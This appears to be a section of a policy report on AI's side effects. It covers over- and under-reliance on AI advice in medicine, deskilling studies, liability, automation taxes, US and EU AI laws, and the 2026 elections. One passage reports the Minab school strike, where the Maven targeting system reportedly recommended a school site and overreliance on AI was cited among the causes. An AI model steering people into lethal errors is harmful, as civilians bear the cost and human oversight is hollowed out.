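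*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were without AI. Other research the paper cites found that junior staff and non-specialists accepted wrong advice more often, and that the AI's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in its mistakes.

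People can also trust AI too little. Alex Moehring and colleagues studied hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of them. Radiologists with access to the tool did no better on average than those without it, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that they and the AI were often relying on the same information. The AI alone would have done better than most of these radiologists, so keeping a person in charge does not always protect patients.

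*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports both problems in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave AI predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI sounded confident. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident. That would save human attention for harder cases, but it depends on the AI being right when it is confident.

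Doctors do not always defer to AI. In a randomized trial, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and left the consultation to the doctor. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as evidence that doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they are trained to use it, or when it is part of a collaborative diagnostic process.

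### Whether doctors lose skills they already have

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on AI for it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń et al. (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

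In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes between periods can be compared with the Polish figures.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
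|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, and their detection rate afterwards was higher than before AI. But the three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did few of the later examinations, and the difference almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The higher rate therefore does not show that the doctors kept part of their gain. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of 2, a range that narrowly excludes a loss as large as the Polish one.

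Neither study assigned doctors to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that a change in patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the Polish result. The Norwegian study followed each doctor through all three phases, but it included few doctors, and patients' reasons for the examination changed between phases. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI later did better examinations, though it studied only six.

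The Polish result is therefore cause for concern, but it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of this risk, because the doctor still has to steer the instrument and inspect the bowel. Doctors would get much less practice if an AI system wrote the whole diagnosis.

### Whether beginners learn to check

The evidence is stronger for people learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

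The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when checking AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and fixed them alone, which probably taught them more.

The average hides large differences between ways of using AI.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
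|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

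These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so greater curiosity may partly explain the better scores. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered months later. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with AI agents, which need less input from the user.

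Other studies also suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it replaces practice. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers. Those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. These contests may select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it.

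Nobody knows how much learning AI prevents across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while the much larger records of AI use mainly show people applying skills they already have.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

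Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets for the US military. It supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, as Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, citing Reuters. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm in earlier American operations in Somalia.

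Maven's part in the Minab strike is less certain. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. The headline overstates this finding, since AI was only one of several factors the officials listed.

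Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web (June 2026). Both companies have a stake in whom the public blames. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a person made the final decision. The cause remains disputed, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

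Even if a person approved the strike, that would not show they exercised judgment. Someone with only a few minutes and the same outdated images as the AI would have had little chance of noticing the mistake. But old images could also have misled people working without AI. To establish AI's role, the Pentagon would have to disclose what the person saw, how long they had to decide, and how often staff rejected Maven's recommendations.

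### Who pays for missed errors and for training

A missed error is an externality only if it harms someone other than those who decided not to check. In the earlier freight company example, each check on an AI booking cost $2.50 and saved, on average, $1 for the company and $3 for its customers and drivers, so the company gained by dropping the checks. Customers might pay extra for careful checking if they could see it, but a patient or a benefit claimant usually cannot.

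Training creates a different externality. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and gets $60,000 worth of routine drafting, so the training is free. If AI can do the drafting for $2,000, the firm has to spend $58,000 more to employ the trainee. It may never recover the money, because a rival that trained nobody can hire the lawyer away a few years later. Each firm wants experienced lawyers to be available but prefers that other firms train them. Like the plants that Bainbridge described, firms that stop training can rely for years on experts who learned the work before it was automated.

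Trainees could accept lower pay in return for training, but many cannot afford to, and minimum wages limit how far pay can fall. A shortage of experts would eventually raise their pay and attract more people, though experience takes years to build. The shortage would matter less if AI improved so much that nobody needed the experts. Openings for beginners have already fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, but it is uncertain how much of the fall AI caused, and no study has yet shown a resulting shortage of experts.

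### Whether liability would restore the checks

The usual correction for harm to clients and patients is liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. If the freight company had to compensate its customers and drivers, each check would save it $4 on average, and it would have a reason to spend the $2.50. American courts sometimes judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, applies to AI oversight. A party is negligent if

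B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. For the freight company, B is $2.50 and P × L is $4, so skipping the check is negligent. If the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, P × L would be 40 cents, and the company could reasonably stop checking.

The formula works less well when skills fade. If the company's staff had forgotten how to do the work, a proper check might take twice as long and cost $5. Skipping it would no longer be negligent, unless the court also asked whether the company should have kept its staff in practice. Courts may also struggle to estimate P for an AI system that fails rarely and unpredictably.

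Liability for an AI's mistakes could fall on the developer instead of the firm that uses the AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that making the firm liable can be desirable only if it leads the firm to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as AI improves. If nobody at a hospital can spot the AI's mistakes, making the hospital pay for them compensates patients but does not improve the checks. Charging the developer would at least give it a reason to reduce the errors.

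Insurance can weaken the incentive too, because a fully insured firm does not bear the loss. Insurers could restore the incentive by charging less to firms whose staff can still do the work without AI. In October 2025, the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed directive to adapt civil liability rules to AI (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026).

Liability gives hospitals even less reason to train people. If a radiologist misses a tumour in 2045 because too few people learned to read scans in the 2020s, the patient can sue the hospital where it happened, but not the hospitals that stopped teaching the skill.

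## Can taxes, agreements and laws change the incentives?

A patient can sue a hospital over a missed tumour, but a café owner has no such claim against an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI, even if the café loses their lunch business. Preventing such losses would require changing the insurer's decision before it dismisses anyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies that might do this, and only a tax on each automated task ends over-automation in their model.

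### Six policies in the seven-firm example

In the main example, seven firms each automate 65% of their tasks, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. If a person's wage for a task is 1, automating the task saves a firm 0.70 but loses it 0.05 in sales. The firm also has to fit AI into its work, which costs more for each additional task it automates. A policy changes how much a firm automates only if it changes the balance between these amounts.

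A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, does not change a firm's incentive to automate, because it raises the firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. It could widen the gap if higher sales attract new firms.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. At a rate of 25%, it cuts the saving from 0.70 to 0.525, but it also reduces the lost sales and the cost of integrating AI by a quarter, so automating 65% of tasks is still the most profitable choice.

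Retraining helps by raising the income replacement rate. Doubling the rate from 30% to 60% would shrink the gap from 30 percentage points to 17. Firms would automate slightly more, but the amount they could automate without harm would also rise, because displaced workers would have more to spend.

Giving workers shares in their company helps less. Even if workers received all the profits, the gap would be 26 points, because they spend only half their income in the sector and most of that goes to rival firms. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave workers would bring back about 7 cents in sales.

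| Policy | Share of tasks that firms automate | Gap from the best joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 30 points |
| Basic income | 65% | 30 points |
| Profit tax | 65% | 30 points |
| Retraining that doubles the replacement rate | 67% | 17 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 26 points |
| Pact among four firms | 50% for members, 65% for others | 21 points on average |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | None |

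Scott, a basic-income advocate, argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the paper's core idea is good but that it is wrong about basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit their result to an equal payment to everyone, and they accept that such a payment would protect living standards. A payment that grew with layoffs would replace some of the lost spending, so it would work more like retraining in the table.

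### Why a pact among firms falls apart

If four of the seven firms agree to maximize their combined profit, they cut automation to 50%, because together they lose four-sevenths of the sales that each automated task destroys. That halves the gap for the members, but the other three firms stay at 65%.

The firms outside the pact gain the most from it. Their profit per task, relative to a world without automation, rises from 0.016 to 0.046, while the members' profit rises only to 0.028. So each firm would prefer that others signed. If all seven signed and cut automation to 35%, each would earn 0.061, but a firm that secretly went back to 65% would earn 0.106.

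An agreement between firms to limit their use of AI would be hard to enforce because rivals cannot easily see how much of a firm's work AI does. By the time they found out, the firm would already have paid for its systems and dismissed its staff, and punishing it would not undo that. The agreement might also break competition law. That risk remains even in a coordination trap like Banerjee and Wang's, where firms could keep to an agreement without enforcement.

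Unions can bargain for severance pay, which makes automation more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend. But most of the sales lost when these workers spend less would have gone to other companies, which have no part in the negotiation.

### How high a tax should be

A tax of 0.30 per automated task charges each firm for the six-sevenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals. The saving from automating a task drops from 0.70 to 0.40, so firms stop automating at 35%.

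If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal payments, each firm earns 0.061 per task, the same as under a perfect pact. If the government keeps the money, each firm earns 0.044 less than it did before AI arrived. Firms would then have good reason to fight the tax, even though it is meant to correct a problem they share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer that the government spend at least some of the revenue on retraining, which would raise the replacement rate and reduce the tax needed later.

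The tax does not have to be exact. Half the ideal rate would close half the gap but recover three-quarters of the lost value, because the first reductions in excess automation recover the most value. But a tax that is far too high can be worse than none. If displaced workers recovered 75% of their income, the best joint automation rate would be 57.5%, and firms would choose 68% without a tax. A tax of 0.30 would lower their rate to 38%, and the loss would be more than three times as large as with no tax.

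That possibility is realistic, since the Pennsylvania study suggests that new work replaced 60% to 75% of earlier pay even before benefits. If central banks can make up for lost demand, this argument for a tax no longer holds, and Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidy may be a better choice.

### Choosing what to tax

To tax automated tasks, a government has to count them. If a firm's accountant used to enter invoices and now checks the entries that AI makes, it is unclear how many tasks the firm has automated. It is no easier to count machines. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

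One answer is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Holtz-Eakin doubts that governments can define those either, but AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, according to an op-ed in The American Prospect. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) rates a token tax as much easier to audit than a levy on layoffs caused by automation. If employers had to pay for each layoff caused by AI, those who now exaggerate its role would have a reason to hide it.

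But tokens measure how much AI a firm uses, not how many people it replaces. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay as much as a call centre that uses the same number of tokens to replace its staff. A small percentage tax would also not reduce flooding, because it would add almost nothing to the few cents it costs to write a manuscript with AI.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends taxing AI services when consumers buy them but not when businesses do. They argue that a tax on robots or computing power would discourage the investment that makes an economy more productive, much as a tax on steel would have during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

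Korinek and Lockwood's exemption covers the uses that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax, because businesses are the ones replacing workers. The proposals differ because Korinek and Lockwood want to replace revenue that governments will lose as wages shrink, while a Pigouvian tax is meant to discourage over-automation. Korinek and Lockwood's approach raises money with less harm to growth if over-automation is small, but it does not address the problem if over-automation is large.

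In other models, the answer depends on how far AI has progressed. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers begin to consider moving into manual jobs. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, call any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile", because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more useful.

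### Whether work would move abroad

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a tax in one country could push automation into others. They suggest international coordination, or border charges like those some governments use for carbon. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without cooperation, multinational technology companies would use tax havens to avoid much of the tax.

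The risk of driving business abroad depends on what the government taxes. Data centres can serve customers from another country. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports a warning from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes on investment, that ending American tax breaks for data centres could send investment overseas. A tax on the AI that American businesses buy is harder to avoid, because it could apply wherever the computers are. An insurer could still avoid it by moving its whole claims department abroad, and its American clerks would lose their jobs anyway.

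### The taxes on offer

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026. *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Roll Call, 2026) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe the main ones aimed at lost work. Leddy describes those aimed at data centres.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would tax | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Reps. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Large AI companies' tokens or revenue | Introduced in August 2026 |
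| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Sen. Kelly | AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' excess profits | Introduced in September 2026, with no co-sponsors that month |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Sanders | A one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares | Introduced in June 2026, with no co-sponsors by September |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act | Rep. Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in August 2026 |
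| Data centre proposal | Sen. Wyden | Data centre operators' receipts | Draft published in August 2026 |

None of these appears to have become law. Any unpassed bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The Casar bill comes closest to an automation tax. While unemployment is 5% or lower, an AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise with unemployment, which partly addresses Choi and Connell's objection to fixed policies. But unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and the unemployment rate doesn't count young people who never find a first job and stop looking.

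At the starting rate of 2%, the tax would barely affect firms' choices. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 0.30 per task, so a Pigouvian tax of 0.30 would double its price. A 2% tax would add only 0.006, and firms would automate 64.4% of tasks instead of 65%. The effect would be even smaller if firms spend only about 3 cents on AI for each dollar of labour they replace, as *Payrolls to Prompts* found.

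The bill's spending could matter more than its tax. Rep. Greg Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the revenue would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. If displaced workers took those jobs, the income replacement rate would rise. Kelly's bill would raise it directly by increasing unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. That would help clerks who soon find similar work, but not those whose pay stays lower for years.

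Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. The bill justifies this by calling AI a public resource built from people's books, art, journalism and code. Public ownership could spread the gains widely while giving employers no new reason to keep their staff.

States have not gone further. A New York bill would charge certain companies 2% of their business income if they use AI or data mining, or if AI displaces more than a set number of their workers, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025). The matching Assembly bill was in committee in January 2026. A company that already used AI would owe the same surcharge whether it replaced one worker or a thousand, so the charge would work like an ordinary profit tax. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh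 Job Displacement Risks* reports that state penalties for replacing workers have struggled to gain support.

In June 2026, California extended its sales tax to software sold as an online service, according to EY's *State and Local Tax Weekly* (2026), but that tax is not aimed at automation. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investing in automation, a policy some researchers call the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

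Removing tax breaks for automation may be easier than adding a new tax. US companies can deduct the full cost of AI equipment at once, and Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to end this deduction for data centres. Leddy reports that experts from across the political spectrum want the tax code to be neutral but disagree about what that means. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants investment in AI taxed about as heavily as labour, while the Tax Foundation wants data centres treated like any other investment.

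### What the main AI laws require

AI laws could reduce the three externalities without a tax, but the best-known ones were written for a different danger. These are the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Puts a price on displacement? | Protects human attention? | Requires human oversight of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | No |
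| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | No | No | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No | No | Yes, for certain uses |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No | No | No |

The three state laws cover developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 makes them publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York will require reports within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The New York law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) traces that threshold to amendments signed in March. Illinois will be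 the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It does not cover a million layoffs or a doubling of the complaints a court has to read. This scope is reasonable for a law about severe accidents, but it means a developer could obey all three laws while the externalities discussed here kept growing.

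The White House accord has a similar focus. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can abandon them if they become expensive, just as a firm can leave a pact on automation.

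The EU's AI Act comes closest to protecting human oversight. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Organizations that use AI for these purposes will have to put trained people in charge who can understand the system and overrule it. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into some regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

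Even when these duties apply, a trained official with only two minutes for each case may not check it carefully. A stronger rule would also require employers to record how often staff overrule the AI, or to test whether staff notice planted errors.

Narrower laws do more in particular fields. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI, to decide whether an insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that 13 states passed or substantially updated AI laws in a single month, covering subjects such as chatbots, deepfakes, the labelling of digital content and health insurance. Labels can help readers recognize AI-written text, but they do not reduce the amount of text waiting for human review.

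### Slow adaptation or failure

People who think the law is failing can point to Congress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted federal law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override many state laws, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who worked on early internet platforms, said that policy in that period arrived "years after the consequences did". He is quoted in support of Sen. Mark Kelly's bill in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by Kelly's office.

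Governments may instead be adapting about as quickly as they should. Researchers still disagree about how many jobs AI has removed, so a large automation tax in 2026 would have been based on guesswork. A sensible government would first collect better evidence, and some are trying to. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require employers to report each year how AI affects their hiring, layoffs and working hours, according to the National Law Review, which described it as awaiting the governor's signature. The bill would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). Connecticut has ordered a study of how to track displacement.

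Waiting is less risky for some harms than for others. If layoffs surge, Congress can raise unemployment benefits within weeks, as it did during the pandemic. In October Wyden proposed a bill that would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Journals and agencies can limit submissions without a new law. But after a decade without training new caseworkers or radiologists, nobody can quickly replace the experienced ones. The case that governance is failing is therefore strongest for human oversight, and Europe's delay matters more than the lack of an automation tax.

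### The 2026 elections and a lawsuit

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose political influence as AI makes them less necessary. The US elections of November 2026 suggest that this has not happened yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, including job losses and electricity bills. Campaign money alone did not decide the results. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well.

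The same analysis found little sign that AI decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The election result therefore gives Democrats an opportunity to regulate AI more than a clear mandate to do so. They were already preparing bills days after the vote, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

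Public support for a tax seems broad. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies. However, campaign groups paid for some of the polls on such taxes, and voters asked about taxing large companies are not told that prices might rise. The election was also an easy test of voters' influence, because most voters still earn wages and governments still need the taxes they pay.

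On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

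The case shows only that citizens can still challenge very powerful companies, since filing a lawsuit is much easier than winning one. A victory might prevent a severe accident, but it would do less about the ordinary harms of adoption, because the order would bind five developers and employers could keep replacing staff with models already on sale.
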